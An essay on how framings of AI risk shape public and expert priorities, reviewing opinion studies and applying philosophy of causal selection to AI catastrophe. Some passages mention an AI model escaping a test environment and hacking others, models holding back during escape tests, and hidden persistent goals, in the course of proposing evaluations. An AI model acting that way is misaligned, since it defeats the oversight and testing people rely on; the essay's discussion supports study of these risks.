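Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 10,800 participants in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 people split equally between the United States and Britain in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

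Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing style wouldn't distort the results.

The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The best evidence of a reduction came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests, and it didn't recur in the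 larger third experiment. In the third experiment, people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence against a large distraction effect on what people worry about. It is weaker evidence about budgets and laws, because a person can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a parliament with time for one AI bill has to choose among them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about a petition for responsible AI development and support for AI governance, but the effects they report in their article are on views of what AI could do, how likely that was and how much it would matter.

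### Agreeing that AI is a priority

Whether people treat AI as a priority depends heavily on how researchers ask. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who attended a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would end in extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose only from 93 to 96 per cent, though strong agreement rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

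These people had chosen to attend the talk, there was no control group, and the speaker helped to write the study. The survey also didn't ask about policies. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates after the talk, while none of the ten self-described experts did and two lowered theirs. A message that persuades the public may therefore have no effect on the people who decide what to fund.

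People can agree that any number of problems should be global priorities, but ranking them is harder. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) drew on a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, carried out for the Seismic Foundation, where two of the authors work. When asked about important problems, respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet in various polls, around 60 per cent said they were concerned about losing control of AI.

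### The message test in which existential risk came last

Trippenbach and colleagues, some of them from the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, then tested which messages might get people to act. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they showed 18 messages to 1,063 people in the United States, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the person picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them take an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

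The jobs framing did best, followed by the children framing. The existential risk framing did worst overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages against each other, so one theme has to come last even if all six would move people to act. Everyone in the test saw a message, so the existential warnings might still have worked better than no message. People also predicted whether they would act, rather than actually signing anything. Three messages are a small sample of what someone could write about a theme, and one line about an AI therapist that made a user doubt what was real sharply lowered the average for mental health.

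A popular theme also doesn't necessarily lead people to a policy. In the foundation's focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs and had a cause of the threat in mind, but they rarely connected it to politics or had a public remedy in mind. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about everyday harms will produce safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit it might instead produce age limits for chatbots and then fade. Their test can't show which is more likely, because people chose between messages rather than policies.

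### Fear, hope and support for regulation

Johanna Roniger's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* came closer to measuring the effect on policy. For her Oxford master's dissertation, funded by Lightspeed Grants, she randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three articles explained that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One focused on the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

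The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most. In the group that read it, 9 per cent called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2 per cent in the control group. The article also produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

Support for a federal agency to regulate AI was higher in all three groups of readers than in the control group, but it didn't differ significantly among the three. Readers of the hopeful article had the highest average support, apparently in part because they had more faith that regulation would work.

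The articles may therefore have affected support for a pause and for a regulator differently, which would be weak evidence that framing affects which intervention people choose. But each person rated the two policies separately, without having to choose between them. Finding a significant difference on only one question also doesn't prove that the effects differed, because that requires comparing the effects directly. Roniger urged caution about her results because she had tested many things without firm hypotheses.

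The experiment also varied the articles' tone more than their diagnosis of the risk, since every article mentioned both misuse and loss of control. There was only one article for each tone, so something else about the texts could have caused the differences. For example, the hopeful article described remedies as well as making readers feel better.

Roniger also noted that Republicans saw more risk than other participants but were less supportive of regulation. A more alarming description might make them more worried without changing their doubts about government.

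### Framings of bias

*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), which concerns bias, is the largest of these studies to ask about a long list of policies. In it, the FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that advises campaigners on communication, describes three experiments with a total of 7,867 American adults. The institute published it in May 2026, but the survey data date from July 2022 to March 2023, so many participants answered before ChatGPT existed, and all of them answered before most of the public debate about extinction.

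Participants spent at least 30 seconds reading a short message, except for the control group, which went straight to the questions. Some messages explained that biased data produce biased results. Others blamed corporations, government inaction or an economy rigged for the wealthy. The policy questions covered topics such as the right to sue AI companies, audits of training data and a new federal regulator.

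The institute's published graphs show effects on what people understood about AI, not on the policies they supported. For example, compared with the control group, agreement that biased generative AI causes harm rose by 6.5 per cent among people given a message that described AI as echoing the interests of powerful people. It rose by 1.75 per cent among those given a version that mentioned echoes of social bias but not power.

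Two features of the design would make it hard to learn how people choose between interventions, even from the policy answers. First, the researchers combined related questions into average scores. If a message raised support for lawsuits and lowered support for audits by the same amount, the average would stay the same. Second, many of the messages recommended a remedy. A reader who blames corporations after reading that "we must come together and demand corporate accountability" may have been persuaded by the message's account of the problem or may simply have taken its advice.

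### How the alternatives change the answer

Polls measure support for policies more directly, but their results depend on which alternatives respondents are offered. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute reported its own survey of 1,007 likely US voters, recruited from online opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent across eight "framings".

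The institute asked eight questions about different proposals, in two formats. In one, 78 per cent preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation. In the other, which offered no alternative, 59 per cent supported national-security testing of the most capable models. A voter could sincerely want the standards and oppose the testing. Majorities supported many forms of oversight, but the results don't show how voters would respond to different accounts of the danger, because the institute didn't randomly assign respondents to different accounts.

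The questions about local data centres are more revealing because they kept the wording of the ban the same while changing the alternative. When the alternative was to allow data centres with no rules specific to AI, 57 per cent of voters chose the ban and 21 per cent chose the data centres. When the alternative included guardrails, 38 per cent chose the ban and 47 per cent chose the data centres.

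Support could fall by these 19 points without anyone changing their mind. Of 100 voters, for example, 38 might like a ban best, while another 19 might like guardrails best, a ban second and no rules least. If the choice is between a ban and no rules, all 57 choose the ban. If guardrails are also an option, the 19 choose those instead, and only 38 still choose the ban.

Wording may have contributed too. The guardrails option included safety, security, transparency, protection against extreme risks, and help for workers such as retraining. A plainer option, such as "data centres that follow federal AI rules", might have drawn less support. To separate the two explanations, pollsters would have to keep the policies the same and change only the words.

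The same thing happened when the institute asked about AI itself. A temporary ban on more powerful systems beat no regulation by 63 to 17 per cent, but lost to mandatory standards by 66 to 21. Campaigners who saw only one of these results might reach opposite conclusions about whether the public wants a ban, depending on which one they saw.

Support for control over AI was higher still. Some 86 per cent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, while only 56 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI. At least 30 per cent of voters must therefore want the switch without being mainly concerned, which is consistent with the earlier point that people who disagree about the danger can agree on limits. But the question included no cost or competing use of the money for respondents to weigh against the switch. It also did not specify what the switch would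 be, which could mean governments controlling access to specialised chips, companies withdrawing a model from customers, or somebody cutting the power to a data centre.

Focus groups offer a possible reason for this gap between worry and support. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) describes sessions with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026, but doesn't name a sponsor. In the first round, participants backed six specific policies, including safety testing and a kill switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred such specific measures to "more regulation".

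Warnings from AI company leaders did little to convince the conservatives in that round. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and participants found catastrophic risk much more plausible. Whether the story persuades people better than the warnings is worth testing, but these focus groups can't establish it, because they weren't a representative sample and Engagious had also rewritten other parts of the script.

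### Whether experts' framings cause their priorities

The public rarely decides how to divide a safety budget, so experts' views may matter more. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in AI. Field emailed about 1,090 people and estimated that one in ten replied. About two thirds were academics. Only 9 per cent were safety researchers, and most of those had been through the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which funded the work.

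Field found two clusters of belief among experts. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. They also wanted AGI sooner. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and put more weight on safety research. The second view closely resembles the goal-and-power framing.

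Seeing AI as an agent may lead experts to give safety a higher priority, or people who already worry about AI may go into safety research and pick up the idea there. Field found that experts who knew more about safety concepts tended to be more worried, and the same two explanations apply. The correlations were also modest. The one between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that people overstate catastrophic risk was −0.23, so either answer statistically accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other.

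Among the public, too, attitudes could shape framings rather than the other way round. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of survey answers, found that whether people saw AI as a risk, an opportunity or both was closely linked to how useful they found it and how engaged they were with it. Someone may call AI an opportunity because they rely on it at work, for example. This study was also observational, so it makes this explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

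In an experiment within his survey, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four passages to read and asked for their views before and after. One passage, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, was about alignment. Another, by the computer scientist Bill Joy, warned about several technologies. The third was a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but Field found no statistically significant effect.

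He took this as a sign that experts' worldviews are hard to shift. The small sample is at least as good an explanation. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, or about 22 for each passage, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

The survey therefore shows that experts' framings correlate with their priorities, but not that the framings cause them. The priorities it measured are also broad, such as when to build AGI and whether researchers should worry about catastrophe. Two experts could give identical answers even if one wanted to fund alignment and the other containment. The selection framing also doesn't fit well into either of the two clusters. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one participant named the belief that it comes from rogue AI rather than from slow structural harms that accumulate. That person could see AI as a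 tool and still be very worried about catastrophe.

### An experiment that would measure the choice

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to the goal-and-power, selection or loss-of-control framing and then measured whether they chose alignment, competition policy or containment.

The nearest model is *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Lundgren and Tallberg, who surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Participants compared pairs of imaginary regulations that varied at random in three ways: whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international. Participants chose regulations that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, a gap about four times as large as that for either of the other features.

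The problem people have in mind may also affect the remedy they choose. Participants in the study preferred governments to companies as regulators of AI in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference for the workplace. Support for international rules was strongest for warfare. But these settings differ in more than how they are described. People who thought AI was riskier also had a stronger preference for safety, but Lundgren and Tallberg didn't assign those beliefs at random.

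A strong test of framing would give readers of each framing the same facts, because otherwise researchers couldn't tell whether readers had responded to the emphasis or had learned something new. Participants could read one story that fits all three framings, in which a company rushes out a system with an unintended goal and then can't shut it down. Only the headline and final paragraph would differ, with the blame placed on the system's goal for one group, the pressure to release it for another, and the company's inability to stop it for a third. A fourth group would read the story with no blame assigned, and a fifth would read about something unrelated.

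None of the versions would mention a remedy. A follow-up experiment could add a recommended remedy to half of the articles, which would show how much of any effect comes from the recommendation and how much from the description of the problem.

Participants would then answer questions on all four outcomes. They could rate the risk, decide how much of a $1 billion public budget to move from other causes to AI safety, say whether the government should act, and divide the AI safety money among the three interventions. The descriptions of the interventions would have to be equally long and detailed, because describing one option in more detail can make it seem more important. The survey would also need to define "competition policy", for example as a rule that slows all developers, because the term could also mean breaking up the largest companies, which is nearly the opposite.

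Suppose each group that reads one of the three diagnoses moves $150 million to AI safety, compared with $100 million in the neutral group, but every group splits the money equally among the interventions. The diagnoses have then raised the priority of AI safety without changing which interventions people favor. If readers told that the goal was to blame give 45 per cent to alignment, and those told that the pressure was to blame give it 25 per cent, framing has changed that too. Researchers should also ask separately how well people think each intervention would work.

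The experiment would need many participants. Suppose researchers count the people who give alignment the largest share. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs roughly this many people:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a rise from 33 to 38 per cent takes about 1,430 people per group, or 7,150 for all five groups. That is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited, though correcting for multiple comparisons would raise the number needed. Detecting a rise from 33 to 43 per cent takes about 370 per group.

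Even 370 people per group is too many for a study of professional AI safety grantmakers. Researchers could instead show each grantmaker several incidents, each with a randomly chosen diagnosis, and ask each time how they would divide a grant. Comparing each person's answers across incidents would require far fewer people. The grantmakers might guess the study's purpose after a few incidents, so the researchers should also analyse the first answers separately. Including some real money in the grant would give participants a reason to answer as they would at work.

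## Whether one framing can be truer than another

An experiment of this kind could show that a framing changes how people divide a grant, but not whether they divide it better. That depends on what would actually cause a catastrophe, which is a reason to judge a framing by its truth. The argument for doing so has three premises:

- Anyone who adopts a framing makes claims about causes.
- Those claims can be false.
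- People who act on a false claim about causes will probably waste their effort.

If all three are right, a funder should find out which framing is true before asking which one is popular or useful.

### Testing the premises

Framings imply causal claims, some much more specific than others. Someone who describes the danger as power-seeking AI implies that the danger would be much smaller if AI systems didn't seek power. Someone who worries about losing control, whatever the cause, implies only that losing it would make things worse. The second claim is less likely to be wrong, partly because it is less specific.

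Causal claims can also be false. W. H. Dray's chapter *Causal Laws and Causal Analysis*, on explanation in history, distinguishes two tests for calling something the cause of an event. The inductive test is whether the event would have happened without the proposed cause. The pragmatic test is whether there is a reason to single out that cause from the other conditions the event needed. The length of Cleopatra's nose fails the inductive test as a cause of the Roman Empire's later course, because historians think the empire would have developed in much the same way without her.

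A factor can be necessary for an event and still not be a cause. Peter Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, discusses a driver who speeds for a while, slows down, and later collides with a lorry at an intersection. If he hadn't sped, he would have reached the intersection at a different time and missed the lorry. But the speeding didn't make an accident more likely, so people wouldn't call it a cause.

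A race between AI companies could be like the earlier speeding if it moves a launch from June to March but leaves the system with the same flaws and safeguards it would have had in June. A disaster in March wouldn't have happened without the race, but blaming the race would be a mistake. If the company also skipped three months of testing, the race made a disaster more likely and is a real cause. Whether the race only changed the launch date or also reduced testing is a question of fact.

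The claim about wasted effort is the weakest of the three. Dray's chapter points out that Florence Nightingale could have discovered that dirt causes disease without knowing about germs. The disease rate fell when she and her helpers cleaned a hospital, and rose if they let the cleaning lapse. A nurse who wrongly blamed the smell might have saved the same patients by cleaning the same wards.

A false framing wastes effort only when an intervention depends on the part that is false, so the truth of a framing matters most for interventions that target one particular mechanism. If a company wrongly thinks that its AI agent has a hidden goal, limiting the agent's access will still be useful, but searching for the goal will achieve much less.

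### A fire with two causes

Pluralists reply that several framings can be true at once, because every event has many causes. A house fire needs both a spark and oxygen, yet people call the spark the cause and treat the oxygen as background.

Philosophers call this choice causal selection. David Lewis called it "invidious discrimination" and said he had nothing to say about its principles. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré tried to work them out in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They argued that people pick out voluntary human acts and abnormal conditions as causes, which is why people blame a fire on an arsonist rather than on the air. But as Lipton explains, what counts as abnormal depends on the place. In a laboratory designed to be free of oxygen, oxygen could explain a fire.

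Experiments have since found regular patterns in these choices. James Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, discusses a measure that Thomas Icard and colleagues proposed in 2017 to predict how strongly people will regard something as a cause. If an effect needs both C and A, and both are present, the measure is:

Strength of C = 1 − P(C) + P(A) × P(C)

Here P(C) and P(A) are how often each factor normally occurs. The rarer factor gets the higher score. The table applies the formula to invented frequencies.

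| Event | Frequency of each factor | Strength of each factor |
|---|---|---|
| Fire in a house | Spark 5%, oxygen 100% | Spark 1.00, oxygen 0.05 |
| Fire in an oxygen-free laboratory | Spark 90%, oxygen 1% | Spark 0.11, oxygen 1.00 |
| AI catastrophe, if misalignment is rare | Misaligned system 10%, race 90% | Misaligned system 0.99, race 0.19 |
| AI catastrophe, if racing is rare | Misaligned system 90%, race 10% | Misaligned system 0.19, race 0.99 |

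In both AI cases, a misaligned system causes a catastrophe only because a company that was racing its rivals deployed it without proper checks. Two people could agree on every detail of what happened and still blame different causes. Someone who thinks that companies always race but that training usually works will blame the system, while someone who thinks that training usually fails but that companies could easily agree to slow down will blame the race.

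For prevention, though, a factor's rarity is a poor guide to whether to target it. In a forest full of dry leaves, someone who wants to start a fire should bring a match, because the leaves are already there, but someone who wants to prevent one could remove either the match or the leaves. Woodward notes that if the person preventing the fire were certain to succeed either way, and only the factors' frequencies mattered, they should be indifferent. A safety funder is trying to prevent something, so the feeling that the rarer factor is the "real" cause is no reason to spend more on it.

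### Deciding what is normal

A factor can also seem abnormal because it breaks a rule. Woodward describes a story used in experiments, in which staff are allowed to take pens from a secretary's desk but faculty aren't. A professor and a staff member each take one, and the secretary then has no pen to write down an important message. People rate the professor's action as more of a cause, although both actions contributed. Similarly, if a law banned companies from racing, people would probably blame a race more for a later disaster, even if the race contributed no more than it would have without the law.

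Dray (1986) argued in *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts* that choosing a standard of normality can involve a value judgement. In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, a peasant blames a famine on drought, while the World Food Authority blames the government for not storing food. Dray suggested that the peasant expects little of the government, whereas the Authority compares its conduct with what other governments do, or ought to do.

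He found the same kind of disagreement between two historians of the Second World War. A. J. P. Taylor considered Hitler's aggressive policies normal for a country that could become the greatest power in Europe, and blamed the other powers for neither restraining Germany nor accommodating it. Hugh Trevor-Roper judged the same policies by the higher standards of more recent diplomacy. People who say that AI companies will always race reason much as Taylor did, so they will tend to look for the cause somewhere other than the racing.

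Opinions about what is normal can also change. Dray pointed out that where hurricanes are unheard of, people blame the hurricane for the damage, but where hurricanes are common, they blame residents who didn't secure their houses. If misbehaving AI systems become a familiar problem, people may stop blaming the systems and start blaming whoever failed to install safeguards. The loss-of-control framing would then seem more natural, even though no one had discovered that it was truer.

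A normal factor can still cause harm. Lipton argued against Hart and Honoré that the drought and the lack of food reserves would each help explain the famine even if both were usual. Likewise, a race to build AI can cause a disaster even if racing is normal in every industry.

### Comparing causes that are all real

The British philosopher R. G. Collingwood imagined a car that stops on a steep hill, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood* (2006). One passer-by, a physicist, explains that driving uphill takes more power than driving on level ground. Another, from a motoring association, holds up a loose cable and tells the driver that the car is running on three cylinders. Collingwood thought both could be right, because explanations conflict only if they answer the same question.

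The three framings can be compatible because they concern separate questions: why a system did harm, why a company released it, and why nobody could stop it.

A funder with one grant to make needs to know where the money would reduce the risk most, and two answers to that question can conflict. The right answer depends on the funder's budget and abilities, but it isn't a matter of taste. Woodward argues that once someone has specified a goal, whether an answer is correct is often an objective matter.

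Some differences between causes also hold regardless of who is asking. Woodward described three in *Causation in Biology* (2009). A causal relationship is stable if it continues to hold when background conditions change. It is specific if changes in the cause give fine control over the effect, or if the cause has one effect and few others. It is proportional if changes in the cause correspond to changes in the effect and the description contains no irrelevant detail. *Causal selection in context* (2025) explains that such properties can justify scientists in emphasising one cause over another, because all causal relationships can vary along these dimensions.

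Stability could favour the selection framing. Woodward's example of a stable cause is malnutrition, which can kill in combination with any of many infections. Racing might similarly lead to disaster when combined with a bad goal, a software fault or a stolen model. However, a misaligned system might also be dangerous in many settings, including at a careful company with no rivals. To compare the two, researchers would need to find out how often each leads to serious harm when the other is absent.

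Specificity probably favours alignment. By changing what they train a system on, developers can influence which harmful things it does and in what circumstances. Slowing a race mostly affects how many systems companies release and how soon. But a funder whose only aim is to prevent a catastrophe might be satisfied with a crude intervention, just as someone putting out a fire only needs to cut off the oxygen.

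Proportionality helps identify descriptions that are too narrow. If a company without competitors would cut the same corners to please its investors, "racing" leaves out part of the cause, and "pressure to release" is a better description. If a system with an ordinary fault would do as much damage as one with a bad goal in the same position, "misaligned system" is also too narrow.

These standards don't always settle an argument. The philosopher Marcel Weber argued that genes are especially important because they have the most fine-grained influence over protein structure. According to *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate*, critics replied that the molecules that control splicing (how a cell edits its copy of a gene) have even finer-grained influence. The answer depends partly on which kinds of influence biologists consider relevant. People comparing causes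 of an AI catastrophe would also have to decide whether they care about influence over its likelihood, timing or severity.

### When the available remedy selects the framing

In one of Collingwood's senses of "cause", a cause is something that people can produce or prevent in order to produce or prevent something else, and he compared it to a handle. Doctors and engineers use this sense, and it explains why the driver on the hill cares about the cable. Collingwood added that if he could flatten hills by stamping on them, the physicist would have been right to name the hill as the cause. Popa (2016), in *Collingwood and Manipulability-based Approaches to Causation*, quotes his remark that "for a mere spectator there are no causes".

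If Collingwood is right, people may sometimes choose a framing because it fits the remedies they already have. An alignment researcher, who can change how a model is trained, would name the model's goals as the cause. A competition lawyer, who can change what companies are allowed to agree on, would name the race between them. A security engineer who can close a network connection would name the connection. Collingwood similarly thought that a chemist, a night-watchman and a city investigator would each name a different cause for the same explosion.

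Looking for a cause that can be fixed is good practice when the people who name the cause are also the ones who will act. A security engineer deciding what to fix this week should look for problems that an engineer can fix. Being told that capitalism was to blame would not help the engineer decide, even if it were true.

Naming the cause one can act on becomes a bias when the engineer gives the same answer to somebody with other tools. A parliament can fund research, change the law and order inspections, so it can act on more causes than any one specialist. Dray's chapter avoids the problem by rejecting Collingwood's claim that a cause must be something the speaker could act on. The cause only has to matter to the inquiry, which may be someone else's.

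Another mistake is to infer that a cause contributes most because it is the one people can change. Woodward points out that lightning is rare but isn't easy to intervene on. How much a factor contributes and how easily people can change it are separate questions, and a funder needs to answer both. A funder who considers only existing tools will also neglect causes that nobody can yet change. Kulveit and colleagues thought that nobody had a plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, which may be a reason to fund research into one.

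Specialists can test their own framing by imagining that their method has stopped working. An alignment researcher who would still blame AI systems' goals is making a claim about the danger, while one who would switch to blaming the race to build AI was reporting what alignment research can do. Both kinds of answer are useful, but a funder shouldn't count them together. If 70 of 100 experts at a conference blame AI systems' goals, and the same 70 work on alignment, the total may mostly reflect who attended.

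### Claims that could separate the framings

People who use different framings sometimes disagree about how causes combine, and evidence can help resolve that. A fire needs both a spark and oxygen. Woodward contrasts such cases with two diseases that can each kill a patient without the other. If an AI catastrophe needs both a misaligned system and a race, removing either would prevent it, but if each is enough by itself, prevention requires removing both.

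Davidson and Kulveit disagreed about whether well-aligned systems would still displace human influence, partly because they meant different things by "aligned". The two sides would first have to agree on a standard, such as requiring that a system tell its users the truth and represent their interests. Researchers could then give systems that meet it to a random half of a few hundred member-owned businesses, give ordinary commercial systems to the rest, and measure each year how often members' votes changed what the business did.

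If members lost as much influence with the well-aligned systems as with the commercial ones, that would support the selection framing, because competition would be displacing people even without misalignment. If they lost influence only with the commercial systems, alignment would look much more like a solution. A trial lasting a few years could still miss a slow decline, or a loss of influence outside these businesses, for example if members kept their votes but the government stopped needing their taxes.

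**Is catastrophe possible without persistent AI goals?** A persistent goal is one that a system keeps from one task to the next. After a serious incident, investigators could test for one by giving a copy of the system a different task in a simulation and seeing whether it still worked towards the same end. Anthropic found no evidence that the models in its 2026 incidents had goals beyond their assigned tasks. This suggests AI can do real harm without persistent goals, but the harm in these incidents was far short of a catastrophe.

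An incident above the $1.4 billion threshold that Stix and colleagues used for loss of control would be stronger evidence if every system involved dropped its aim when its task ended. Several incidents like that would be a good reason to move money from detecting hidden goals to limiting access. If the worst incidents instead involved systems that kept an aim across tasks and worked around attempts to correct them, that would support the goal-and-power framing. A few years without either kind of incident would be weak evidence for either framing.

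To test whether containment holds as AI becomes more capable, one team could instruct each new model to break out of a sealed test environment while another team used AI of the same generation to strengthen the environment. If the escape rate stayed flat or fell over several generations, a funder would have some reason to rely on containment. If it kept rising despite the better defences, the funder should put more weight on alignment or on limiting how capable the systems become.

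Showing that a model rarely escapes would take many trials. If a model fails to escape in 300 independent attempts, its true escape rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That is far too high for a system that gets thousands of chances a day. A model might also hold back during the test, so a successful escape is more informative than a failed one.

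If AI systems repeatedly escaped containment, that would be evidence that people are more likely to lose control of them. It would also be evidence that containment, the remedy most closely associated with the loss-of-control framing, works less well than its supporters hope. Neither finding would make the framing false, so a funder could reasonably keep it and pay for a different remedy.

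## Choosing a framing to persuade

A funder who has found the right remedy may still be unable to carry it out alone. Grants can pay for research, but a rule that slows every AI company needs a parliament to pass it, and a treaty needs several governments to sign it. People who want such measures often describe the danger in whatever way will win the most support.

People who choose a framing to persuade have a serious argument for doing so. An accurate warning can't prevent harm if everyone ignores it, and every description selects some facts over others, so refusing to think about wording doesn't make it neutral. Thane Ruthenis's *Reframing the AI Risk*, an online essay from before the release of ChatGPT, illustrates the effect of wording with a well-known experiment about a disease that threatens 600 people. One treatment saves 200 of them for certain. The other has a one in three chance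 of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. When researchers described the first treatment as saving 200 lives, 72 per cent of participants chose it. When they described it as letting 400 people die, only 22 per cent did.

The same experiment shows a weakness in the argument. People who changed their minds because of the wording could change back as soon as an opponent reworded the choice. And although every description leaves something out, one that only omits details is better than one that includes something false.

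A persuasive framing also has to lead to a useful remedy. Suppose a blunt warning about extinction has a 10 per cent chance of producing a law that cuts the risk by 30 per cent, while a campaign about jobs has a 40 per cent chance of producing a law that cuts it by 5 per cent. The expected reductions are 3 and 2 per cent. The jobs campaign is the better choice only if its law would cut the risk by more than 7.5 per cent.

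### What an advocate owes the audience

Advocates have a duty not to mislead people. The public will bear the burden of a safety law through taxes, higher prices or slower progress in medicine, and people can't judge whether the law is worth it if they are wrong about what it does.

A duty to disclose one's main reason for concern is easier to dispute, because an argument about jobs is equally good whoever makes it. But people use a speaker's reasons to predict, for example, which amendments the speaker would accept and when they would consider the problem solved.

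Suppose Maria thinks AI could cause human extinction. She also expects it to destroy many jobs, which worries her less. She has read that warnings about jobs did best in the Seismic Foundation's message test, so she campaigns on jobs.

If her leaflets discuss jobs while her website explains that extinction is her main concern, she is only choosing what to emphasise. A doctor does much the same by telling a smoker who isn't afraid of cancer how much money he would save by quitting. The savings are real, and the smoker can ask about cancer at any time.

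Now suppose a journalist asks Maria why she started the campaign, and she says she wanted to protect jobs. She is lying about her reasons, even if everything she says about AI is true. Her conduct is harder to judge if nobody asks and she never mentions extinction. She hasn't lied then, but some of her supporters might have wanted to know that extinction was her concern.

Her silence matters most if the two dangers call for different laws. If her bill required licences only for the largest AI models, it might stop the release of a dangerous system, but employers could still replace their staff with smaller models. The bill would do almost nothing for a call centre worker who had joined the campaign to keep her job.

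That worker would also hold a false belief, though Maria never stated it. She might write in a leaflet that AI could replace a third of the town's office workers, then ask readers to support the bill. Each sentence is acceptable alone, but together they suggest that the bill would save those jobs. Maria could foresee this and prevent it by adding a sentence that explains what the bill would do.

She could test her campaign by imagining telling her supporters her main reason the day after the bill passes. If they would say they still got what they wanted, her emphasis has probably done no harm. If they would feel she had recruited them for something else, she should tell them the reason now.

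Maria might object that a little concealment is trivial compared with human extinction, but someone equally sure that slowing AI would cost millions of lives by delaying cures could say the same. If both mislead the public, voters can't find out who is right. Experts disagree widely about the probability of extinction, so Maria should also want an audience that can notice if she is mistaken.

### AI as a machine without a will

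Ruthenis proposed a more thorough change of vocabulary. Talk of AGI sounded like science fiction to outsiders, and taking it seriously could harm a researcher's career, so some who were privately convinced of the danger kept quiet. Ruthenis wanted a framing that these people could support in public without embarrassment. It also had to lead companies to act more safely and be honest and accurate enough to survive scrutiny.

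Ruthenis suggested a framing that avoids words such as "intelligence" and describes AI systems as mechanisms without a will, like other software. Programmers often barely understand large programs, which have bugs and security holes, and most people would think it mad to put an unaudited program in charge of critical infrastructure. The comparison supports interpretability research and keeping poorly understood systems away from important work. Once people accepted it, advocates could move on to examples in which AI systems behave more like agents.

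One reader replied that talk of "bugs" is dangerously misleading because it implies that developers know what they want and only need to program it more carefully. This is a good objection, because a programmer can usually fix a bug by correcting the faulty instruction, but nobody wrote an instruction that makes a neural network deceive its users. A company persuaded by the comparison might hire people to audit its code, find nothing wrong and feel safe. Ruthenis's framing could therefore pass the test of containing no lies and still leave people with a false belief.

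Another reader expected machine learning researchers to recognize a phrase like "advanced software security" as a euphemism adopted by people worried about AGI. Presenting the argument in stages makes this more likely. Physics teachers also start with a simplified theory, but their students know that the course continues. Officials have more reason to feel tricked if they agree to audits of commercial software without knowing that the same advocates will later ask for limits on research.

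The software framing also left out companies' own experiments with powerful models, which Ruthenis considered the real issue. Ruthenis suggested extending the framing to include "glitches" that spill over into the environment, borrowing language from nuclear power and pollution. The gap looks more serious now, since all four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 happened during tests rather than during customer use.

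Company leaders now warn openly about losing control of AI, so there is less need to disguise that concern, but they still care about tone. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei complained that some of the least sensible people had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024, using language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanding extreme action without enough evidence. He thought a backlash had been inevitable. Speakers can follow his advice to discuss risks soberly without hiding what they fear.

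### "Gradual disempowerment" as a label

Ruthenis hoped that more people would join the cause if advocates stopped talking about AI systems with wills of their own. Richard Ngo was worried about the effects of broadening the appeal in this way, and predicted in an online exchange with Jan Kulveit that people would misuse the term "gradual disempowerment". Those uncomfortable with the idea of an AI takeover could use the term to count themselves as part of AI safety when it suited them, without considering the claim that AI systems might seize power.

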